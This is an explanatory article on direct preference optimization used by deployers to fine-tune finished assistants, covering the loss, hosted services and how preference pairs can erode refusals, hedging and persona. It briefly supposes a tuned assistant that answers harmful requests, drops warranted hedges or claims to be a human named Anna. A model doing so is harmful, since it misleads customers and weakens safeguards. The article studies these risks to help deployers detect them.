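# Downstream Direct Preference Optimization and Its Effect on Refusals and Honesty

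## Fine-tuning a finished assistant on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Researchers at Stanford University introduced it in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was used to train the first widely used chat assistants. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model (a second network that scores answers). It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the start of training.

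AI developers use DPO while they build an assistant, and companies that deploy a finished assistant use it to fit the assistant to their own customers and house style. Downstream fine-tuning is further training of an already aligned assistant by the organisation that deploys it.

A pretrained model only continues text. Its developer then trains it on example conversations and on judgements about which answers are better, until it declines harmful requests, flags doubtful answers and keeps a consistent character. A deployer who fine-tunes the finished assistant can change these habits, because none of them sits in a separate component that later training leaves alone. Some hosts, such as Google Cloud with its adapters, freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on, but the add-on still changes how the whole model behaves. A shop that trains its assistant on questions about delivery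 times may therefore also change how the assistant responds to a request for stolen card numbers, without intending to or noticing.

### The traits and the training methods

Suppose an outdoor equipment shop puts an assistant on its website. The assistant's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. If testers send it 100 messages asking for other customers' home addresses and it declines 93, the rate is 93%. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as a question about which spray kills moths in a wool sweater. Testers need to measure both, because training that makes an assistant more willing to answer requests in general can fix over-refusal but also lower the refusal rate.

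A hedge is wording that marks an answer as uncertain, such as "The tent should fit two adults, but I'm not sure about the older model." Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a calibrated assistant reports 80% confidence in each of 50 delivery dates, about 40 of those parcels should arrive on the predicted day. Hedging and calibration can change separately. A model may stop hedging while its underlying probabilities stay accurate, or it may keep hedging but do so at random.

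Persona means the assistant's stable character, tone and self-description. The shop's assistant is courteous and a little dry, and it tells any customer who asks that it is an AI.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers. A shop might supply the question "Will these boots arrive by Friday?" with the answer it wants, "Yes, they'll be with you on Friday." A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. The shop might keep that reply as the chosen answer and add "They should arrive by Friday, though the courier has had delays this week" as the rejected one. Whoever marked the pair may have only wanted shorter replies, but the chosen answer is also more certain, and the training file doesn't record which difference was the reason for the choice.

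Offline training uses answers collected beforehand, as when the shop exports last month's chats and trains on them. On-policy training uses answers that the current model produces during training. For example, the half-trained assistant answers fifty questions about boots, a grader scores the answers, the weights change, and the cycle repeats. Standard DPO is offline, while the reinforcement learning fine-tuning that Google Cloud sells alongside it is on-policy, with the model sampling several responses to each prompt for a reward function to score. The difference matters for side effects because if an assistant begins to answer harmful requests halfway through an offline run, those answers never enter the data and are never penalized.

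### Where deployers get their pairs

Much of the preference data comes from running the assistant. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals, pairwise comparisons and scored feedback. In July 2026 the company added a preview service that collects thumbs and feedback labels from users of deployed agents, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Microsoft says one advantage of DPO is that many customers struggle to assemble enough example answers for SFT but often already have preference data from user logs, A/B tests or small annotation efforts.

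A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer, but DPO needs two answers to the same question, so the developer has to find a second one or have a model write it. Google Cloud accepts exactly two completions per prompt and only the scores one and zero, so a slight preference is recorded the same way as a strong one.

Deployers can also make pairs on purpose. When an employee rewrites the assistant's draft before sending it, the edited text becomes the chosen answer and the draft becomes the rejected one. A second AI model can pick the better of two answers according to written instructions. Or a deployer can rewrite a batch of ordinary replies to match its style guide and treat the originals as rejected.

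Each route introduces something the deployer did not intend. A customer who asks for a neighbour's order history and is politely refused may well click thumbs-down, and a careless export then labels the correct refusal "rejected". An AI judge applies its own biases at scale. With style-guide pairs, the problem is more often what the deployer measures afterwards. Microsoft's *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide*, a training lab built around a trail-recommendation agent, uses pairs to repair the agent's tone. Its agenda includes a tone pass rate before training and a comparison afterwards, but no test of refusals or accuracy.

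A single example answer gives the model something to imitate, and a preference pair adds an answer to move away from. But the pair does not indicate which difference between the two answers was the reason for the label. The sample pairs in the providers' own instructions show how easy it is to include an unintended difference.

Microsoft (2026) illustrates its file format with a question about the capital of France. The chosen answer is Paris, stated without a hedge, while the rejected answer, "I think it's London," is both wrong and hedged. Training on many such pairs could make a model less likely to name false capitals, to say "I think", or both.

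In OpenAI's sample, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen answer gives a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F, while the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. The sample's list of tools is empty and its prompt contains no forecast, so the model can't know whether either answer is correct. Training on this pair still rewards it for giving precise numbers over a vague answer.

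Google Cloud gives an example preference pair for the question "What is my favorite fruit?" in which "Apple! Apple! Apple!" is preferred to a plain sentence that also names the apple. The model has no grounds for either answer, and the two differ only in style. SFT on the preferred answer would train the model to make the unfounded claim as well as to use the exclamation marks. In DPO, the claim has less effect on training because both answers contain it.

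Three companies each wrote a pair to explain the method, and none of the three chosen answers includes an admission of not knowing something. These are toy examples meant to show the data format, so they aren't evidence of what real deployers upload.

### Hosted services in late 2026

A deployer can run DPO on its own machines with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Many prefer to upload a file and let a host do the training, and the selection of available hosts is changing quickly.

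OpenAI still offers DPO but is winding down its whole fine-tuning platform. It closed the platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned models run only until their base models shut down, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027, eight days after the deadline for new jobs.

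The same OpenAI models remain available for longer at Microsoft. As of May 2026, Microsoft's Foundry service offered both SFT and DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but only SFT for the open-weight models it listed, including Llama 3.3 70B. Microsoft's published schedule lets existing customers train the GPT-4.1 models until at least 14 April 2027 and run the fine-tuned models until October 2027.

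Google calls its version preference tuning. The forum announcement *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* identifies it as DPO, and the worked example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* trains the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud still listed it as a supported tuning method in November 2026. Together AI, which rents out computing power for open models, also documented a DPO service in the summer of 2026, as did Amazon in AWS's *DPO*, a guide for its SageMaker platform.

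The hosts largely agree on what DPO is good for. OpenAI recommends it for summaries that focus on the right things and for chat messages with the right tone and style. Google Cloud lists subjective preferences, helpfulness and conversational tone. Microsoft's list includes brand voice and reducing harmful output. Together AI presents DPO as a way to refine a model that already works, or to remove a particular failure by pairing it as the rejected answer with the behaviour the deployer wants. Deployers can also use SFT to adjust tone and helpfulness, and Microsoft tells customers to start with it for most projects, including those that target style and tone.

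These fine-tuning runs are small compared with the training that made the assistant. Google Cloud advises using at least 100 to 500 examples and says a typical preference dataset has hundreds to thousands of pairs. A shop's few hundred pairs will probably contain no harmful requests, so the assistant would get no practice in refusing them.

The hosts' safety checks fill part of that gap. Once a job finishes, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions, hate, violence and sexual content involving minors. If too many test examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft described two checks in March 2025. The first automatically screens the training data and fails the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity. The second tests the tuned model for harmful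 responses before the customer can deploy it. Google Cloud's overview and preference-tuning guides mention no check of either kind, though Google may well run some without describing them there.

OpenAI also screens uploaded files, at least some of the time. In the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reproduces the rejection message for a training file deemed unsafe, and complains that OpenAI's own moderation model had flagged none of its entries. Screening could be a particular problem for DPO. To protect refusals, a deployer might write pairs in which the prompt is a harmful request, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer is a harmful reply, so the file would contain the material that screens are meant to catch.

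All these checks concern harmful content. An assistant that has stopped hedging, or has begun claiming to be a human shop assistant called Anna, can pass all 13 of OpenAI's categories. A model can also refuse less often than before and still meet the pass threshold. OpenAI urges customers to run their own evaluations. Default metrics will not help much with this. Those that Google Cloud collects automatically are the preference losses on the training and validation pairs, which measure how well the model has learned to separate chosen from rejected answers.

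### What counts as equivalent data

Deployers mostly want pairs that favour compliance, brevity or a brand voice. Whether DPO on such pairs erodes refusals, calibration and persona more or less than SFT depends on the SFT data. If a deployer compares DPO on 500 pairs with SFT on 5,000 unrelated help-desk transcripts, the result reflects differences between the datasets as much as between the methods. The data are equivalent when SFT trains on the same prompts as DPO and on the chosen answers from the same pairs. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes how to build this dataset by using each prompt's accepted response as the target.

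Google Cloud strongly recommends one or two passes of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) over the preferred answers, followed by preference tuning from the resulting checkpoint. OpenAI recommends the same order. For a deployer who follows this advice, the practical comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO. The order matters for safety because DPO penalises distance from its starting model, which is now normally the SFT model rather than the original assistant. If SFT has already lowered the refusal rate, the penalty holds the model near that lower rate.

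Given the same pairs, DPO uses more information than SFT because it also trains on the rejected answers. Suppose a customer asks how to get a security tag off a jacket, and the chosen answer explains how to bring the jacket and receipt back to the store. If the rejected answer is a curt "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", DPO lowers the probability of words the assistant also needs for requests it ought to decline, whereas SFT does not train on that sentence. If the rejected answer instead describes how to force the tag off with a magnet, it gives DPO an explicit example of what to avoid, which SFT lacks. Training on rejected answers can therefore damage a trait or protect it, depending on which answers the deployer supplies.

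Training with DPO and SFT on the same data does not ensure that both change the model by the same amount. DPO runs the model on two answers per example where SFT uses one, and the two methods need different learning rates. If DPO halves the length of the shop's replies while SFT shortens them by a tenth, DPO may remove more hedges only because it shortened the replies more. A fair test therefore reports the intended gain alongside the damage, and ideally compares the two methods when they have shortened the replies equally.

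## How DPO and supervised fine-tuning change a model

When trained on the same preference pairs, SFT raises the probability of the preferred answer, while DPO widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers, which can happen in several ways.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. That product is tiny for a full sentence, so both methods work with its natural logarithm, which is measured in nats and is at most zero, usually well below. An increase of one nat makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely, and an increase of ten makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

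### The SFT loss

Training lowers a number called the loss. For SFT it is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer ("w" for winner), and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. Each training step computes the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. For a single example, this moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely.

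The rejected answer doesn't appear in this loss, but SFT still affects the alternatives because the probabilities at each step must sum to one. Suppose the outdoor shop's assistant has written "Yes, the warranty" and gives 50% to "covers", 30% to "should" and 20% to everything else. If the example answer continues with "covers", SFT raises that token's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.5. It lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability, which is 0.3 for "should". SFT on confident answers can therefore make hedges less likely too, although its effect on the score for "should" weakens as "should" becomes rare.

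### From a penalised reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the objective behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward that scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The goal is the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

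where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the answers that $\pi$ itself gives. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when $\pi$ starts giving answers that were rare under the reference model. Beta sets the price of that distance.

The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

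The best model keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It puts the probability that someone prefers $y_w$ to the rejected answer $y_l$ ("l" for loser) at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the term cancels. With the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, the loss is the negative log of the probability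 of the recorded preferences:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big]$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the log probability of answer $y$ under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the number of nats the answer has gained since training began. The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the chosen answer's gain and the rejected answer's gain.

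### The gradient and the weight on each pair

For a single pair the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the bracket is the SFT direction, which pushes the model towards the chosen answer. The second term pushes it away from the rejected answer with the same coefficient. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. The model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin starts at 0 and every weight at 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. If training moves a pair the wrong way, to a margin of −2, its weight rises to 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the model degenerate.

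The reference model appears only inside $m$. It can make the update from a preference pair smaller, but it never changes the update's direction or pulls the model back towards its old behaviour.

The margin also measures how much training has changed the relative probabilities of the two answers, not the probabilities themselves. Every pair therefore starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the assistant would almost never have given the rejected answer. A pair can also have a clearly positive margin while the model still finds the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared average log probability per token after DPO training and found that it was higher for the chosen answer in only about half of the training pairs.

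### One pair about a warranty

A customer asks, "Does the warranty cover water damage?" The chosen answer is "Yes, the warranty covers water damage." The rejected answer is hedged, "Yes, the warranty should cover water damage, but please check the terms for your model." Suppose beta is 0.1 and the chosen answer starts at a log probability of −16 nats, or −2 nats for each of its eight tokens (counting words and punctuation marks).

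At the start of training, the margin is zero and the DPO loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. With $\beta = 0.1$, once the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses has widened by 10 nats, the margin is 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1) = 0.313$. The loss is the same whether the gap widened because the chosen response became more likely or because the rejected one became less likely.

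| Change since training began | DPO loss | SFT loss on the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 16 |
| Chosen answer gains 10 nats | 0.313 | 6 |
| Rejected answer loses 10 nats | 0.313 | 16 |
| Chosen answer loses 5 nats, rejected answer loses 15 | 0.313 | 21 |

The SFT loss would fall sharply if the chosen answer gained 10 nats, stay the same if only the rejected answer changed, and rise if both answers became less likely. The DPO loss is the same in all three cases, although customers would see quite different behaviour. If the flat answer has gained 10 nats, the assistant gives it about one time in 400, up from one in nine million, and presumably gives close paraphrases far more often. If only the hedged answer has become less likely, the assistant might say almost anything else. If both answers have become less likely, some other reply has taken their place. Razin, Malladi and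 colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the chosen answer's probability, and note that the DPO loss allows it because only the gap between the two answers has to grow.

The chosen answer's log-probability can rise by at most 16 nats, because its probability can't exceed one, while the rejected answer's can fall without limit. At beta 0.1, the full 16-nat gain alone would produce a margin of 1.6, where the pair's weight is still 0.17. The longer training runs, the more of any further improvement on this pair has to come from making the hedged reply less likely.

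Both answers in the pair open with "Yes, the warranty", so the log probability of those four tokens appears on both sides of DPO's subtraction and cancels exactly. DPO therefore does not directly train the "Yes", just as it does not directly train the "apple" in Google Cloud's favourite-fruit pair. SFT trains on all eight tokens of the chosen answer, including the "Yes", even if the warranty excludes flooding.

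The two answers diverge at the next token. There, DPO raises the raw score of "covers" and lowers that of "should" by equal amounts, without pushing on any other token. From that point on, it pushes up four tokens of the flat answer and pushes down fourteen of the hedged one. SFT's push against "should" fades as "should" becomes rare, but DPO's is as strong at a probability of 0.1% as at 30%. It weakens only as the margin of the whole pair grows.

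This persistence can cause trouble when the rejected answer was never likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, splits the DPO gradient into chosen and rejected parts. When the rejected answer is easy to rule out, the loss is small, but the weight often doesn't shrink the rejected part enough, so that part stays too large and noisy. The paper attributes unstable training to this part of the gradient rather than to preference optimization itself. Deployers are likely to produce such easy pairs if they have a second model write deliberately bad answers or if they pair a good reply with an absurd one.

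### How a push reaches other prompts

No prompt has weights of its own. A training step on the warranty question changes the same weights that the assistant uses for every other question, and a first-order approximation shows where the effects go. Write $g(x,y)$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. After one SFT step, the log probability of some other answer $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$ changes by about

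$$\eta\; g(x',y') \cdot g(x,y_w)$$

and after one DPO step by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\,g(x',y') \cdot g(x,y_w) \;-\; g(x',y') \cdot g(x,y_l)\,\big]$$

The dot product is positive when the weight changes that make one answer more likely also make the other more likely. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies this kind of step-by-step analysis to SFT and then extends it to DPO.

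Another customer might ask whether a camping stove works at 4,000 metres, and the assistant usually replies, "It should, but please check the manual." The warranty pair isn't about stoves, but its rejected answer also contains "should" and "but please check", and a model probably produces those words in much the same way in both replies. The second dot product, which SFT doesn't have, is then large, and the minus sign in front of it makes the cautious stove reply less likely.

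SFT on chosen answers can also make rejected answers more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference pairs. The log probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the chosen ones, and sometimes exceeded it. The dot product explains this, since two replies to the same prompt share vocabulary, topic and register. But OPT-350M had never been a chat assistant, so much of the shared gain may have come from learning what a dialogue looks like. A finished assistant has little of that left to learn, so for its hedges, the competition between "covers" and "should" may matter more than the resemblance between the two replies.

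The training file doesn't record why a pair got its label, and the loss can't recover the reason. The two warranty answers differ in certainty, in length (eight tokens against 18), in politeness, and in whether they send the customer to the terms and conditions. The margin is one number for the whole answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a lack of credit assignment, because the method compares entire responses and a single mistake in a long answer counts against all of it. Any weight change that widens the margin lowers the loss. The model could become more certain about warranties, which may be all the shop wanted, or write shorter replies, or stop saying "please check".

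Over a whole dataset, the pushes that point the same way add up and the rest largely cancel. Suppose a shop has 400 pairs about tents, boots, refunds and warranties, and the chosen answer is nearly always the shorter and surer one. Because the topics vary but nearly every pair pushes the model to hedge less, this can become the main thing the model learns, even if the shop never thought about it. Similarly, if curt refusals are often the rejected answers, training can change how the model words its refusals.

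Some direct evidence indicates that the push against rejected answers has most of its influence on prompts unlike the training data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO gradient into positive learning, towards the chosen answer, and negative learning, away from the rejected one. On prompts like those in training, positive learning accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final state, and negative learning had no clear effect of that kind. On unfamiliar prompts, negative learning did shape the result, later in training. The paper suggests this as a reason why DPO may generalise better than SFT. For a deployer, this means that if the negative push carries a wanted change over to new prompts, it can probably carry over an unwanted one too.

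### What beta limits and what it leaves free

The larger beta is, the faster the weight on a pair falls as the gap widens. At beta 0.1, the gap must widen by 10 nats for the weight to fall from 0.5 to 0.27. At beta 0.5 it must widen by 2 nats, and at 0.01 by 100. The survey by Xiao and colleagues cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which a smaller beta generally improved performance, until very low values drove the probabilities of a few tokens to extremes and the model broke down.

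*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommends a beta above 0.1 and up to 0.5 for models that are already aligned, such as a finished assistant that a developer fine-tunes further. KTO is a different method from DPO, but the paper describes KTO's beta as having a similar effect.

Even on the training prompts, beta constrains the model less than the phrase "penalty on distance" suggests. As the warranty table shows, it governs the ratio between two answers' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that DPO and IPO, a related method, keep this ratio near its old value but don't keep either probability near its own old value. When there are too few constraints, which the paper considers almost always the case, many different models satisfy the loss equally well.

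The labels further weaken beta's effect. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when people always prefer one answer, the Bradley–Terry formula can match the data only with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal model gives the other answer a probability of zero whatever the value of beta. If people preferred the flat warranty answer only 80% of the time, and the data contained both verdicts in that proportion, the best margin would be $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, or about 14 nats at beta 0.1. But a shop's file normally contains each pair once, with one label, so the observed preference is 100% and the best margin is infinite. The model stops short of that margin only because training ends. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback,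 the separate reward model fits such labels imperfectly, which helps keep the trained model near the reference. DPO loses this benefit because it has no separate reward model.

DPO constrains answers outside its data even less. In the original objective, the KL divergence is an average over the answers that the current model gives. If a half-trained assistant starts giving, 10% of the time, an answer that the reference model gave once in a million, that answer adds about 1.15 nats to the divergence, and on-policy training samples and penalizes it. DPO does not sample answers from the model during training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the pairs cover only part of what the model might say, a DPO-trained model can end up infinitely far from its reference model in KL, even though the derivation of DPO starts from a penalty on that distance.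 A real language model gives every answer some probability, so in practice the distance would be finite, but it could still be very large. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly finds that, even with unlimited pairs, the solution can be arbitrary for answers the data do not cover.

The DPO loss has no term for a prompt that is absent from the data. If no pair contains a request for stolen card numbers, no value of beta directly limits how the shop's assistant responds to one. A larger beta helps only indirectly, by making the warranty and boot pairs stop changing the model sooner. On-policy training has the same gap because it computes the penalty only on its training prompts. Song and colleagues propose a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on fresh answers from the current model. In summarisation, the hybrid was judged better than DPO and stayed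 closer to the reference model. The added prompts need no preference labels, so in principle they could include requests that the assistant ought to refuse.

Small learning rates, which keep each update small, probably account for much of the restraint on DPO that people credit to beta. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common learning rates are 0.00002 for SFT and 0.0000005 for DPO, a fortyfold difference. The paper derives SFT from the same kind of penalised objective as DPO and finds that the reference model's term becomes a constant, so it does not restrain SFT's updates. Lowering the SFT learning rate to compensate raised the win rate after a later round of DPO by up to six percentage points, from 15.6% to 21.5%, on instruction-following tests that did not measure refusals. Meng and colleagues found that models trained with their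 method, which has no reference model, also stayed close to the starting model in practice. They credit a small learning rate, the general robustness of language models and varied data, which a few hundred preference pairs about camping gear would not provide.

Neither SFT nor DPO is inherently safer. SFT usually makes larger updates and has no reference model, but it suppresses a hedge less strongly as the hedge becomes rare. DPO makes smaller updates and gives each preference pair less weight as the pair's margin grows, but it directly lowers the probability of the rejected answer and continues to do so after that answer has become rare.

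### IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Several offline methods change one or more parts of the DPO loss, and three of these parts matter for side effects. The reference model is the starting point from which the loss measures change. The negative term lowers the probability of rejected answers. An SFT anchor rewards the chosen answer's own probability, so widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers is not enough to minimize the loss.

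Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, sets a target for the gap, whereas DPO always rewards widening it. Its loss is the squared difference between the gap in nats and $1/(2\beta)$. At beta 0.1 the target is 5 nats, and if the gap grows past that, the gradient reverses and narrows it. All three outcomes in the warranty table have a gap of 10 nats, so IPO, like DPO, gives them all the same loss, which for IPO is as high as before training, when the gap was 0. The target is also the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal when the true preference is slight and weakens it when the preference is strong.

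Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, doesn't need pairs of answers. Each answer is labeled desirable or undesirable, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The loss compares an answer's gain over the reference model with a baseline that estimates how far the model has drifted overall. It pushes desirable answers above the baseline and undesirable ones below it. If the model makes a good answer more likely through a crude change that raises everything, the baseline rises too and the loss doesn't improve. But the implementation estimates the baseline by matching prompts in a batch with answers to other prompts in the same batch, so the baseline misses drift on prompts absent from the training data.

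KTO also handles suspect labels differently from DPO. When a customer clicks thumbs-down on a correct refusal and the rest of the data supports refusing, DPO gives the resulting pair more weight, up to a limit of one. KTO's weight shrinks towards zero for any answer far from the baseline in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this protects against noise but risks ignoring hard, correctly labelled examples. The protection is absent at the start of training, when every answer is at the baseline.

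SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model. It compares the two answers' average log probabilities per token and trains the model to make the chosen answer's average higher by a set margin. Because the loss depends on the model's current probabilities rather than their change from a reference model, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin gets little weight from the start. Averaging per token also means that SimPO scores the warranty outcomes differently, while DPO scores them the same. The gap per token widens by 1.25 nats if the chosen answer gains 10 nats, by 0.56 if the rejected answer loses 10, and by 0.21 if both fall.

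Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from Hong and colleagues, also has no reference model. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss plus a term that compares the odds of the two answers. An answer's odds are the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it, computed from per-token averages. The extra term has a small weight, between 0.1 and 0.25 in their experiments with larger models, so the method is mostly SFT with a mild push against the rejected answer.

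| Method | Reference model | Negative term | SFT anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | None | The whole loss |
| DPO | Yes | Rejected answer; fades as the margin grows | No |
| IPO | Yes | Rejected answer; reverses beyond a fixed gap | No |
| KTO | Yes | Any answer with an undesirable label | No |
| SimPO | No | Rejected answer, averaged per token | No |
| ORPO | No | Rejected answer, with a small weight | Yes |

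An SFT anchor keeps the chosen answers likely but doesn't preserve the assistant's earlier habits. If the chosen answers are flat and confident, the anchor in ORPO trains the model to answer that way, just as plain SFT would. None of the six losses has a term for prompts that the deployer left out of the training data.

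## When DPO makes the preferred answer less likely

The DPO loss can improve while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as in the last row of the warranty table. In 2024 several research groups reported that this happens in practice. In October of that year, Razin and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement and classified it by where the lost probability goes. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to answers that are much worse or mean the opposite.

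### Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never"

Earlier researchers had attributed the drop in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or the round of SFT that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested a simpler case, training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asks the model whether a statement, such as one about the ends justifying the means, is something it would say. They gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B a short round of SFT on such answers, then 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with beta at 0.1. They repeated each test on ten prompts and discarded unstable runs. Preferred answers lost probability in this setup, and also when the researchers skipped the SFT or replaced DPO with IPO.

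Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered its probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" shifted probability to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Pairs with opposite meanings did less harm. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but nearly all of that probability went to variants of the same word, in lower case or with a space in front.

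These figures give the largest drop between any two training steps, so they include dips that later reversed. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average in all eight stable OLMo-1B runs. By step 25, a variant of "no" had gained 0.90 and "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers. In Gemma-2B, "No" ended the 100 steps about 0.84 more likely than it began, which doesn't count as displacement under the paper's definition. So DPO can move a model towards the opposite of the chosen answer while the loss falls steadily, but in these runs it did so only briefly.

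### Why similar answers cancel

At each position, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, and its raw score is the dot product $W_z \cdot h$. For one-token answers, the gap in log probability between the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ is therefore $(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}) \cdot h$. Training widens this gap partly by moving $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, where anything the two vectors have in common cancels out.

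Suppose each vector has two components, one for negation and one for emphasis. "Yes" is $(-2, 0)$, "No" is $(2, 1)$ and "Never" is $(2, 3)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves $(0, -2)$. The negation components cancel, so the pair only teaches the model to be less emphatic. A step that moves $h$ by $(0, -1)$ lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, and doesn't change the score of "Yes". If the model started at 60% "No", 30% "Yes" and 10% "Never", it now gives 42% "No", 57% "Yes" and 1% "Never". "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the pair required, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

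Razin and colleagues prove a general version. At any moment during training on a single one-token pair, the chosen token's log probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this sum is:

$$W_{y_w} \cdot W_{y_l} \;+ \sum_{z \neq y_w,\, y_l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\; W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

The first term measures how similar the two answers' vectors are. The second is large when the vectors of tokens that already have high probability point the same way as the difference. The tokens whose vectors align most with the difference also gain most. In all six combinations of model and answer pair the researchers measured, the part of the difference at right angles to the chosen token's vector was longer than the part along it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part at right angles had length 3.14 and the part along the vector had length 0.16, so hardly any of the push was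 in the direction of "No".

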